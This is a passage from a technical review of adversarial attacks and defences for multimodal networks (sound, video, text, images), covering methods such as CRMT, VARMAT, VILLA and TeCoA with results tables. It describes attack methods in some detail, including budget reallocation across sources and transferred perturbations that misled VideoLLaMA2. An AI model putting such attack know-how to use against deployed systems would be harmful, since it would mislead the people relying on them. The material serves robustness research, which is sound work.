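The fraction is large for a source that does not separate the correct class from the others. If the fraction is 0.05 for sound and 2 for vision, vision accounts for 98 percent of the sum, so the vision branch gets nearly all the extra training signal. This weighting is a soft version of worst-source training, applied to clean data. An intermediate version of the formula in the paper's appendix puts the sum where it would favour the stronger source, so engineers should copy the final version.

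The second step keeps the branches and class vectors fixed and trains only the weights $a_{i,k}$ to maximise the average guaranteed radius. This radius is for attacks on all sources, so the step does not directly target the worst single-source attack.

Yang, Wei and colleagues tested the two steps separately on UCF-101. Each step improved robustness, but the orthogonal vectors alone did not. The second step alone corrected the imbalance only slightly, probably because changing the weights cannot make up for a poorly trained branch.

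### Results with sound and vision

The main experiments used three video datasets. Kinetics-Sounds has about 22,000 ten-second clips of 31 human actions, and VGGSound has about 180,000 clips in 309 classes. Both provide sound and vision. For UCF-101, the sources were colour frames and optical flow. Each branch was a ResNet18, a common image network. The attacks were PGD and a one-step gradient method, with the Euclidean norm of the perturbation limited to 0.5 for attacks on both sources and 1.0 for attacks on one.

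On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy in percent was:

| Training | Clean | Vision deleted | Sound deleted | Vision attacked (PGD) | Sound attacked (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 64.3 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 11.0 |
| gradient modulation | 65.1 | 46.3 | 20.7 | 62.4 | 11.6 |
| Gradient-Blending | 70.4 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 15.7 |
| adversarial training | 65.6 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 63.2 | 36.9 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 32.7 |
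| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 69.8 | 46.4 |

Peng and colleagues' gradient modulation slows learning in the stronger branch. Gradient-Blending, from Wang, Tran and Feiszli, adds a separate loss for each source and weights the losses by how much each source overfits.

Sound was clearly dominant after ordinary training, and adversarial training hardly changed that. Yang, Wei and colleagues say this dominance is why sound attacks had such a strong effect, but judging from their results, it is only part of the explanation. After CRMT, the network was slightly more accurate with vision alone than with sound alone, yet attacks on sound still did far more damage than attacks on vision. Gradient-Blending also removed most of the imbalance but raised accuracy under sound attacks by less than 5 points. Sound was probably easier to perturb within this budget, whichever source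 the network relied on.

The attack budget may favour the sound attack, since a Euclidean distance of 1.0 is not equivalent for frames and sound. Attacking the vision lowered the original network's score by less than 3 points, while deleting it lowered the score by 16. Attacking the sound lowered the score more than deleting it did for every network in the table except the one with adversarial training alone. Even the most robust network would have scored 62.6 percent instead of 46.4 if it had detected the attack and ignored the sound, as Yang, Lin and colleagues' odd-one-out network is designed to do.

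Adding CRMT to adversarial training increased accuracy by 9.5 points under sound attacks and by 10.6 points on clean inputs. The attacks lowered accuracy by about 29 points both with and without CRMT, so adding it improved accuracy but did not reduce the accuracy lost to the attacks.

The results under PGD attacks on both sources were less favourable to balancing:

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF-101 | VGGSound |
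|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 26.8 | 43.1 | 5.6 |
| gradient modulation | 27.0 | 37.7 | 6.9 |
| Gradient-Blending | 34.4 | 20.5 | 17.4 |
| adversarial training | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.9 |
| CRMT | 46.8 | 43.3 | 12.4 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 60.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |

On UCF-101, Gradient-Blending raised clean accuracy from 74.2 to 78.4 percent but halved accuracy under attack. Prototypical Modal Rebalance (PMR), another balancing method, also reduced robustness on UCF-101, to 29.2 percent. This is possibly because these methods train the weaker branch to use features that are informative but easy to perturb. That explanation is consistent with the bound, since a larger margin does not help if sensitivity grows faster than the margin. CRMT alone had almost no effect under PGD on UCF-101, and combining it with adversarial training added only about half a point on UCF-101 and VGGSound.

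### Does balancing cost clean accuracy?

Equal reliance is a poor goal when one source is much better than the other. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, consider a weighted average of two sources' outputs, with $w_1+w_2=1$. If the sources' errors are independent, the prediction's variance is $w_1^2V_1+w_2^2V_2$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the two outputs. This is smallest when the weights are inversely proportional to those variances. With variances of 1 and 3, weights of ¾ and ¼ give a prediction variance of 0.75, while equal weights give 1.

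Wei, Luo and Luo's experiments include AVE, a dataset of audio-visual events on which sound alone reached 62.2 percent accuracy and vision alone 31.4 percent. Ordinary fusion reached 66.2 percent. Three methods that balance the branches by adjusting their gradients reached only 63.6 to 65.6 percent, while their method, which allows unequal reliance on the two sources, reached 72.9 percent. Gradient-Blending and several other methods also improved on ordinary fusion, so strengthening the weaker branch need not reduce accuracy. The loss in accuracy seems to come from holding back the stronger branch. *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias* (2025) likewise finds that most balancing methods reduce performance on the dominant source.

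Xu and colleagues varied the strength of balancing on CREMA-D. Moderate balancing raised accuracy, but the most balanced networks did worse than moderately balanced ones, and sometimes worse than the network without balancing. Across their seven datasets, nearly all the methods improved clean accuracy when tuned for it.

The best weights for clean accuracy can differ from the best weights under attack. Ordinary variance measures how much a source's predictions fluctuate on natural data, whereas $\tau_i$ measures the worst effect of a deliberate change. Predictions from a microphone could be steady on clean recordings and still be very sensitive to a computed perturbation. Relying less on the microphone would then improve robustness but lower clean accuracy. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* measures large differences in vulnerability between sources.

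### Does the bound hold for non-linear fusion?

The original bound assumes that source 1 affects only its own features. If the branches exchange information before the final layer, perturbing source 1 also changes the margin of source 2. Yang, Wei and colleagues extend the formula by adding these cross-effects. Let $\tau_{ij}$ be the most that the margin of source $i$ can change per unit of perturbation in source $j$. The indicator for source 1 becomes

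$$\eta_1 = c_1\tau_{11}+c_2\tau_{21}.$$

The guarantee still holds, but lowering $c_1$ no longer removes the influence of source 1, because some of that influence now passes through $c_2$. With more complex fusion layers, dividing the score difference by its greatest rate of change with respect to each source still gives a valid radius, but it no longer separates a branch's quality from its weight in the fusion.

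Experiments with such networks gave mixed results. On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang, Wei and colleagues applied CRMT to a network whose branches exchange features midway. Accuracy with the sound deleted rose from 20.3 to 31.7 percent, but accuracy under PGD attacks on both sources rose only from 32.1 to 33.6 percent. On VGGSound, they applied only CRMT's first step to a transformer trained from scratch, since both inputs influence all of its internal features. Accuracy rose from 22.8 to 23.7 percent under PGD attacks on the sound, but fell from 43.1 to 42.8 percent under attacks on the visual input. The accuracy of a pretrained transformer on Kinetics-Sounds rose much more, from 8.7 to 20.8 percent under attacks on both sources.

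Newer work extends the theory more than the evidence on attacks. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) applies a similar bound to late fusion, in which each source makes its own prediction. Its method lets the dominant source guide the weaker one. *SAGG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a guaranteed radius for separate branches with a linear classifier, but tests its method on noise, missing inputs and natural imbalance. During training, SAGG discards any example in which a source's features have an unusual overall size. This would make it difficult to combine with adversarial training, because the filter could remove some of the attacked examples the network is supposed to learn from.

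## Directing training at the most vulnerable source

The vulnerability indicator that Yang, Wei and colleagues derived is simplest for networks with separate branches and a linear last layer. For almost any fusion network, engineers can compute a rougher score by multiplying the size of each source's features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Junrui Zhang, Xinyu Zhao and colleagues base a training method called VARMAT on this score. On a sentiment-analysis dataset, VARMAT raised accuracy from 55.76 to 68.49 percent under PGD attacks on the network's internal features. However, a network trained in the same way scored only 9.58 percent under an attack on the inputs themselves.

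### A score from one backward pass

The attacker in this study adds a perturbation $\delta_m$ to the features $x_m$ that the network has computed from source $m$. The limit on its size is proportional to the size of the features:

$$\|\delta_m\| \le w_m\,\lambda\,\|x_m\|, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The attack strength is $\lambda$, and $w_m$ is the share of the budget that goes to source $m$. An attacker who treats $M$ sources alike gives each a share of $1/M$.

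For small perturbations, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_m \delta_m \cdot g_m, \qquad g_m = \nabla_{x_m} L.$$

The attacker does the most damage by pointing each $\delta_m$ in the direction of $g_m$ and using the whole budget. The loss then rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\,\|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|.$$

The vulnerability score of source $m$ is $v_m=\|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|$. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all sources.

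*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) supports using gradients, since it reports that the average gradient norm closely tracks how vulnerable a network is. It also proves that, before training, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of input features. VARMAT's score probably grows the same way because $\|x_m\|$ increases with the square root of the number of features if their typical size stays the same. A source with a hundred times as many features could therefore start with ten times the score simply because it is larger.

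The score includes the feature norm only because the attacker's budget is proportional to it. With a fixed budget $\epsilon_m$ for each source, the same derivation would give $\epsilon_m\|g_m\|$, and the sources might rank differently.

### An attacker who reallocates the budget

Junrui Zhang and colleagues first use the scores to strengthen the attack. They divide each score by the sum of all scores, which gives a fraction $s_m$, and set the budget shares to

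$$w_m = \frac{e^{s_m/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}.$$

A low temperature $T$ concentrates the budget on the most vulnerable source, and a high one spreads it evenly. Suppose three sources have scores of 6, 3 and 1. With equal shares, the loss rises by about $3.3\lambda$. With $T=0.5$, the shares are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, and the loss rises by $4.2\lambda$. With the whole budget on the first source, it rises by $6\lambda$.

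To first order, then, the best attack of this kind targets a single source, so worst-source training at full strength would already cover it, as in the linear model. The main tests did not reach this single-source case because they used $T=0.5$, which limits any one of three sources to 79 percent of the budget.

### Why training penalises only the gradient

The obvious next step is to train on the reallocated attack. Junrui Zhang and colleagues decided against this because they use *fast adversarial training*, which needs only one attack step per example. Several fast methods start each attack from the perturbation computed in the previous epoch, and that perturbation may no longer fit if the source's budget has changed in the meantime. VARMAT instead keeps the budget shares equal and adds a penalty to the loss:

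$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) + \beta \sum_m \|g_m\|,$$

where $g_m$ is the gradient on the clean example and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The feature norm is missing because a network could reduce the full score by shrinking its features towards zero, which might destroy the information they carry.

Without the feature norm, however, the penalty can give more weight to a less vulnerable source. For example, sound with a feature norm of 100 and a gradient norm of 0.05 has a score of 5, while text with a feature norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.2 has a score of 2. Sound is more vulnerable, but text contributes four times as much to the penalty. Training can also lower the penalty without making the network more robust. Doubling a source's features and halving the weights applied to them halves the gradient norm but leaves the predictions and the score unchanged.

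The penalty's focus on vulnerable sources is also weak because every norm in the sum has the same coefficient. Reducing a large norm by 0.1 therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount as reducing a small one by 0.1. This contradicts Junrui Zhang and colleagues, who argue that vulnerable sources automatically get more weight because they contribute more to the sum. A single norm over the features of all sources would concentrate more on the largest gradient. For gradient norms of 6, 3 and 1, it would weight changes in them by 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15.

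Engineers who implement VARMAT should also check the published pseudocode. It adds the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it, and it draws a random starting perturbation only in the first epoch.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments used HighMMT, a transformer designed for many kinds of input. The CMU-MOSEI dataset consists of video, sound and text for judging a speaker's sentiment. UR-FUNNY has the same three sources, for judging whether a passage is humorous. AV-MNIST pairs images of digits with sound recordings. Junrui Zhang and colleagues perturbed features because some data, such as medical tables, have no natural limit on what counts as a small change.

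The experiments combined VARMAT with four fast training methods. FGSM-RS starts from a random perturbation. FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO reuse perturbations from earlier epochs, and FGSM-PCO also has a loss term to help a network recover from catastrophic overfitting. Training lasted ten epochs at an attack strength of 0.01, and the tests used strengths of 0.2 and 0.5. With three sources, a strength of 0.5 lets the attacker change each source's features by a sixth of their norm.

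An example counts as robust only if the network classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly. This rule prevents the anomaly in Yang, Lin and colleagues' film-review experiment, where one network scored higher under attack than on clean data. At strength 0.5, the percentage of examples that withstood a ten-step PGD attack was:

| Training | CMU-MOSEI, without / with VARMAT | UR-FUNNY, without / with VARMAT | AV-MNIST, without / with VARMAT |
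|---|---|---|---|
| no adversarial training | 0.00 / – | 5.20 / – | 0.12 / – |
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 / 68.49 | 40.45 / 56.43 | 1.78 / 3.08 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 / 68.58 | 49.43 / 57.18 | 0.35 / 11.08 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 / 67.46 | 46.50 / 54.25 | 1.22 / 4.50 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 / 65.58 | 41.21 / 59.55 | 1.17 / 5.70 |

VARMAT improved every result under attack. On CMU-MOSEI it changed clean accuracy by at most about one point in either direction. The gains there were smaller at attack strength 0.2, between 1.1 and 3.6 points, because the plain methods already reached 72 to 74 percent.

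The scores on the other two datasets are less impressive compared with guessing. UR-FUNNY has two classes of about equal size, so a network that always gave the same answer would score about 50 percent under any attack. All four plain methods did worse than that, and VARMAT did 4 to 10 points better. On AV-MNIST, which has ten classes, the best result of 11.08 percent is about what a constant answer would score. That network's clean accuracy also fell, from 67.72 to 62.16 percent.

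The gains of 11 to 22 percent that the abstract reports are in percentage points, and each is the largest on its dataset across all the training methods and attacks.

After VARMAT, an attacker could still gain by reallocating the budget among the sources, which would hardly help if the sources were equally vulnerable. On CMU-MOSEI with FGSM-PCO, reallocation lowered robustness by 8.1 points without VARMAT and by 7.4 points with it. With FGSM-RS, the attacker gained more from reallocation with VARMAT (3.6 points) than without it (0.6 points). VARMAT seems to have made the networks less sensitive overall without removing most of the imbalance. In a separate test with attacks on one source at a time, robustness improved most for the most vulnerable sources and stayed about the same for the others.

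### Did the targeting cause the gain?

An ablation on CMU-MOSEI compares VARMAT with simpler ways of concentrating on the weakest source. The table again shows robustness under PGD on all three sources at strength 0.5:

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack all sources equally | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| attack only the most vulnerable source | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
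| reallocate the attack budget by score | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
| penalise only the most vulnerable source | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
| VARMAT | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

The second row is a test of per-branch training. Junrui Zhang and colleagues attacked the undefended network, found video its most vulnerable source, and then trained only on video attacks. Compared with training on attacks on all sources, the results were 1 to 4 points worse for three of the methods and 3 points better for FGSM-PCO. They report no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, training on video attacks alone raised robustness from zero to more than 50 percent in every case, even though the test attack also perturbed sound and text. Attacks on the video features probably caused most of the damage to the undefended network.

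Reallocating the budget during training did far worse than leaving it equal. The conflict with reused perturbations may explain this for three of the methods, but FGSM-RS also lost 20 points, and Junrui Zhang and colleagues say it does not reuse them. If their code follows the pseudocode, which draws a random start only once, then FGSM-RS did reuse perturbations. Otherwise its failure needs another explanation. Variable budgets can work with fast adversarial training. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each training image its own budget according to how confident the network is about it, and adjusts the labels to keep training stable. The bandit rule in RobustVLA likewise improved robustness by changing which perturbation it used most.

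Penalising only the most vulnerable source achieved between 37 and 63 percent of VARMAT's gain, so spreading the penalty over all the sources worked better than applying it to one. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the penalty itself. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an image classifier with a gradient penalty and no adversarial examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 51.58 percent, compared with 56.12 percent for three-step adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. The penalty worked only in networks with smooth activation functions. With ReLU, a common activation function that has a kink at zero, accuracy on unattacked images collapsed and robustness barely improved.

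VARMAT's penalty also acts like training against a much stronger attack. To first order, a training attack of strength 0.01 on three sources adds $\tfrac{0.01}{3}\|x_m\|\,\|g_m\|$ to the loss for each source. VARMAT also adds $\beta\|g_m\|$, with $\beta=1000$ on CMU-MOSEI. This second term is larger unless the source's feature norm is above 300,000. The plain methods trained at strength 0.01 without this penalty, then faced attacks 20 and 50 times as strong. Training them at a strength of 0.1 or 0.2, or adding a penalty that treats all the features as a single source, would show how much of the gain depends on treating the sources separately.

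The most vulnerable source may also differ from one example to the next, which a single ranking for the whole dataset cannot capture. *Band Together* (2026) describes recommender systems that use product images and descriptions, where some users' recommendations are more sensitive to the image and others' to the text. An attacker who wants to promote a product to many users at once therefore gets image and text gradients that serve different groups and conflict with each other. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* scores the vulnerability of each training example by its distance from the decision boundary, but does not score sources. Combining the two ideas would require a score for every source of every example, and VARMAT's backward pass could compute these scores.

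### A variant that was robust only in feature space

Junrui Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the full score, including the feature norm, as the penalty. Under the feature-space PGD attack these networks did better than VARMAT, with 75.83 percent for FGSM-RS and 72.80 to 74.52 percent for the other methods. That is nearly as high as their clean accuracy. The researchers suspected overfitting to the attack's constraints and repeated the test with PGD on the inputs at strength 0.1:

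| Penalty | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient norm times feature norm | 7.15 | 29.51 | 13.74 | 2.76 |
| gradient norm only (VARMAT) | 9.58 | 50.03 | 39.33 | 53.67 |

One likely reason for the collapse is that a feature-space attack changes only the output of the encoders, the layers that compute the features. Suppose an encoder turns each film clip into a single feature, $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative. A feature-space attack of strength 0.5 can move $+1$ only to $+0.5$, so the answer stays the same. An attacker who changes the clip itself may be able to make the encoder output $-1$. Training against feature perturbations rewards a network for moving its fragile computations into the encoder, where those perturbations can't affect them.

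VARMAT can have the same problem. The FGSM-RS version, which had the largest gain on CMU-MOSEI, scored hardly better than the failed variant on the input-space test. The other three versions scored much better. The comparison does not include the plain training methods, so it does not show whether VARMAT improved robustness to input attacks at all. The input-space attack was also unrealistic because it could push values beyond the range that real data can have.

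Even in feature space, the tests were fairly mild. The only attacks were FGSM, PGD and the reallocated versions. Each of the ten PGD steps was a tenth of the budget long, so a perturbation that starts at zero reaches the limit only if every step points in the same direction. Junrui Zhang and colleagues took their rule for counting robust examples from the paper that introduced AutoAttack, but they did not run AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks that includes one without gradients. Such a test matters especially for this method because penalizing gradients may make them less useful to an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. An adaptive attacker could also try the full budget on each source in turn and keep the most harmful result.

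### Training against attacks on sound and video over time

The best attack may depend more on what the sources have in common than on which source is weakest. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, which Zeliang Zhang, Susan Liang and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in April 2025, introduces two attacks of this kind on networks that recognise actions from sound and video. Both attacks perturb the two sources together.

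The *temporal invariance attack* targets content that stays the same throughout a clip, such as a guitar always in view. For each branch, the attacker averages the features at each moment and measures how much this average varies over time. The attacker then searches for perturbations that keep this variation low while raising the classification loss. The attacker also computes gradients on randomly scaled, masked, blurred or mixed copies of the clip, which makes the perturbation less dependent on one network.

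The *modality misalignment attack* pushes the sound and video features apart by lowering their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The published formula would always give 1 or $-1$, because it divides by the norm of the vectors' product instead of the usual product of their norms. Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues had already attacked fusion networks by decoupling their sources in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (2021), and found that ordinary adversarial training did not protect the networks enough.

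Zeliang Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks on a 27-class version of Kinetics-Sounds. The combined attack fooled them in 95.2 percent of cases, although the attacker had computed the perturbations on only one of them. Perturbations computed on a group of such networks also misled VideoLLaMA2, the large model that Hussain and colleagues attacked through sound, on 74 of 100 clips, compared with 41 for the best earlier method.

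In a preliminary test, masking part of the video lowered accuracy by 12.3 points more than masking the same share of the sound, so the network relied mainly on vision. Yang, Wei and colleagues had found sound dominant on Kinetics-Sounds, using a different network. An engineer therefore has to find the most vulnerable source by measuring the trained network, because it cannot be inferred from the dataset.

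The training method uses the combined attack but computes fewer perturbations. It divides each clip into segments, samples some of the moments in each segment, and finds one perturbation that works for all the sampled moments. It then applies that perturbation to every moment in the segment. A curriculum varies the difficulty in cycles. Each cycle starts with few sampled moments, few switched-off neurons in the fusion layer and few attack steps, and all three numbers rise together until the next cycle begins.

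Under the combined attack, the three methods that include adversarial training did 10.9 points better than the two that do not, one of which is the defence from Tian and Xu's *Can Audio-Visual Integration Strengthen Robustness Under Multimodal Attacks?* (2021). The new method beat the runner-up, CRMT with adversarial training, by 2.28 points on average over the eight networks, and by 2.2 points on MIT-MUSIC, a set of 685 videos of musical performances. These margins are small, and the new method had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. A test with single-source attacks would show whether the training also helps when one source is clean.

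Changing the difficulty during training accounts for little of the improvement. On one network, sampling 20 percent of the moments and switching off 20 percent of the neurons throughout training raised the defence rate by 3.8 points over ordinary adversarial training. Gradually increasing both percentages from 5 to 20 added another 0.8 points with a linear schedule and 1.4 with a cosine-shaped one. Keeping both at 5 percent, or switching off 40 percent of the neurons, reduced robustness.

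Sampling more moments makes the defence stronger but lengthens training, and beyond a certain share, it adds little robustness. Zeliang Zhang and colleagues show this trade-off as a trend. The time saved also depends on how many random copies of each sampled moment the attack processes. With a fifth of the moments and five copies of each, the attack would process as much data per step as ordinary PGD on the whole clip.

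## Perturbing embeddings in vision-language training

Networks that combine images with text are hard to train on text attacks, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Engineers can either search for harmful word replacements or perturb the vectors that represent words inside the network. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) perturbs the vectors, using a method called VILLA. VILLA raised accuracy on clean inputs but gave no advantage on questions that people had written to fool a model. Later methods attack the pixels of the image and leave the text clean. The largest of them produced a network that classifies 60 percent of test photographs correctly under an attack that reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

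### Why text forces a choice

Before a network processes a sentence, it looks up each word or word fragment in a table and replaces it with its *embedding*, a vector of several hundred numbers. An attack during training can change the words before this lookup or the vectors after it.

Attacks of the first kind search over word changes and keep the most harmful one. For its text attacks, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) uses BERT-Attack, which modifies, inserts or deletes words. With 50 candidates for each word of a ten-word question, there are 500 ways to replace one word and 112,500 ways to replace two. Practical attacks try only some of these, but each attempt requires a run through the network, and the new sentence must still have the same correct answer.

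An *embedding-space perturbation* adds a small vector to a word's embedding. PGD works as it does on pixels, but the perturbed embeddings may not correspond to any sentence. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "cat" at (1.0, 0.2), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "car" at (−0.5, 0.9). With a Euclidean budget of 0.2, an attacker can move "cat" to (0.9, 0.35). No word has that vector, so nobody could type a question that produces it.

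Training within this budget does not cover word replacements either, because the nearest other word, "dog", is 0.45 away. Training with a budget of 0.5 would cover "dog", but it would also teach the network to give the same answer to "Is there a cat?" and "Is there a dog?". An embedding budget therefore cannot easily include harmless rewording while excluding changes of meaning.

For images, too, training can perturb either the pixels or the features computed from them. A feature perturbation skips the layers that compute the features, which is why one variant of VARMAT did well in feature space but failed against attacks on the inputs.

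### How VILLA trains

Gan and colleagues applied VILLA mainly to UNITER, a transformer for images and text. A separate object detector with fixed weights finds regions in the image and computes a feature vector for each one. UNITER processes these vectors together with the word embeddings. VILLA perturbs either the region features or the word embeddings, but not both at once, and leaves position information unchanged.

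Let $v$ stand for the region features and $w$ for the word embeddings. The training loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&L\big(f(v,w),y\big)\\
&+\max_{\delta_v} L\big(f(v+\delta_v,w),y\big)+\max_{\delta_w} L\big(f(v,w+\delta_w),y\big)\\
&+\alpha\Big[\max_{\delta_v} D\big(f(v+\delta_v,w),f(v,w)\big)+\max_{\delta_w} D\big(f(v,w+\delta_w),f(v,w)\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines have the same form as the sum that Yang, Lin and colleagues minimise for their fusion layers, so VILLA gives no priority to the weaker source.

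The last line keeps clean and perturbed predictions close. $D$ measures how much the two predicted probability distributions differ, by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the perturbed one, $D$ is 0.54, although the answer is still "yes". If both probabilities are 0.6, $D$ is zero. The term penalises a change in confidence whether or not the answer is right.

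To save computation, VILLA reuses gradients that ordinary PGD training discards. A backward pass that computes how to change the perturbation can also compute how to change the weights, at almost no extra cost. VILLA averages the weight gradients from all the attack steps and then updates the weights once:

```
for each batch (v, w, y):
    d_v, d_w = small random perturbations;  g = 0
    repeat K = 3 times:
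        g = g + (1/K) * gradient of the full loss for the weights
        move d_v to raise the loss and D, with w clean
        move d_w to raise the loss and D, with v clean
        scale back any perturbation that exceeds the budget
    change the weights using g
```

Tu and colleagues' adversarial mesh persisted from batch to batch, but VILLA starts each batch with new random perturbations. The training attacks are also weak because the network learns from the random start and from the perturbations after one and two steps, but never from the final ones. In the visual question answering experiments, each step was 0.001 long, so the perturbations used for training lay within 0.002 of their random start.

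### Gains on clean inputs

Gan and colleagues used the same procedure in pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, UNITER learns from captioned images by filling in hidden words and judging whether a caption belongs to an image. The smaller version had 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining followed by 100,000 adversarial steps, and the larger one had 425,000 and 75,000. Adversarial fine-tuning on each task followed. The results on clean test data, in percent, were:

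| Task | UNITER, small | VILLA, small | UNITER, large | VILLA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions about photographs (VQA) | 72.91 | 73.67 | 74.02 | 74.87 |
| choosing an answer and the reason for it (VCR) | 58.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| checking a sentence against two images (NLVR²) | 77.85 | 79.30 | 79.98 | 81.47 |
| judging whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE) | 78.28 | 79.03 | 79.38 | 80.02 |
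| finding the image for a caption (Flickr30k) | 72.52 | 74.74 | 75.56 | 76.26 |

Averaged over six tasks, adversarial pretraining alone gained 0.51 points, adversarial fine-tuning alone 0.82, and both together 1.15.

These gains are unusual because adversarial training on images normally lowers clean accuracy. VILLA seems to work by preventing overfitting. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned another model, LXMERT, with VILLA, its accuracy fell on the training data and rose on the validation data. The choice of which source to perturb also made little difference. On VQA, the small model scored 73.50 with perturbed images, 73.50 with perturbed text and 73.59 with both. That choice would presumably matter more for a method meant to protect a vulnerable source.

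Much of the gain on VQA also came from the loss term that keeps predictions on perturbed embeddings close to those on clean ones. In a comparison of fine-tuning methods, adversarial training without that term raised the small model's score only from 72.70 to 72.82, while the full loss raised it to 73.29. Gan and colleagues state that their goal was the model's final performance, and they did not test the model against attacks.

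### Was VILLA more robust?

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, Li, Gan and Liu (2020) ran the first broad test, using nine sets of difficult questions and edited images. They tested generalisation and state explicitly that they did not study adversarial robustness. VILLA raised the small UNITER's accuracy on reworded questions from 64.56 to 65.35 percent. It also reduced the share of answers that changed when an irrelevant object was removed from the picture, from 8.47 to 7.07 percent. On VQA-CP, where common answers in the training data are rare in the test data, VILLA lowered accuracy slightly, from 46.93 to 46.39 percent.

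Li, Gan and Liu also proposed MANGO, which replaces PGD with a small network that learns to turn random noise into harmful embedding perturbations. MANGO periodically replaces this network with a freshly initialised one, since such a small network can get stuck. It also blanks out random image regions and inserts placeholder tokens at random points in the text, which makes the training questions longer, like many of the test questions. Across ten benchmarks, the small UNITER averaged 40.98, VILLA 42.37 and MANGO 42.80. The blanked-out regions and inserted tokens explain a good deal of MANGO's advantage. On one set of logically combined questions, perturbing the image features raised accuracy from 50.00 to 52.54 percent, and blanking out regions as well raised it to 55.20.

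Questions written by people to fool a model were a harder test. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, paid annotators to find questions about a photograph that a leading model answered wrongly. After other people checked the questions, 28,522 remained. This is a kind of single-source attack, since the image stays the same, but the attacker can ask anything instead of being limited to small changes. The small VILLA answered 25.14 percent correctly and the small UNITER 25.16 percent. The large VILLA scored 25.79 percent and the large UNITER 26.94 percent. Always giving the most common answer for the type of question would have scored higher than all four, at 27.39 percent.

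In the same experiments, VILLA also scored about a point lower than UNITER on ordinary VQA questions, the reverse of Gan and colleagues' result. Sheng and colleagues may have used only VILLA's pretrained weights and fine-tuned them without attacks, in which case their results are better evidence about adversarial pretraining than about the full method. Neither study ran PGD on the pixels or a computed word-replacement attack, so VILLA's robustness to those attacks is unknown. There is little reason to expect much robustness, because the training perturbations were tiny.

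### TeCoA: attacking pixels while the text stays fixed

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$ that map their inputs into the same space. It classifies a photograph by comparing the image's embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a cat" and picking the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no training on the particular classes. In fusion-network terms, CLIP has two branches, with cosine similarity in place of fusion layers.

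Small changes to the pixels defeat CLIP easily, and ordinary adversarial training is a poor remedy. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that it breaks the alignment between images and text on which zero-shot classification depends. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, therefore put the text into the loss. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), minimises

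$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}},$$

where $t_k$ is the sentence for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. The loss pulls the attacked image towards the right sentence and pushes it away from the others. The sentences' embeddings stay fixed, and training changes only the image encoder.

Mao and colleagues found that robustness improved over CLIP by an average of more than 31 points on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried training a *visual prompt*, a small learned addition to the input, instead of the encoder. This worked better than fine-tuning the encoder when the loss didn't include text, but worse when it did. The original attack was mild, with two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025).

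### FARE: keeping the original embedding

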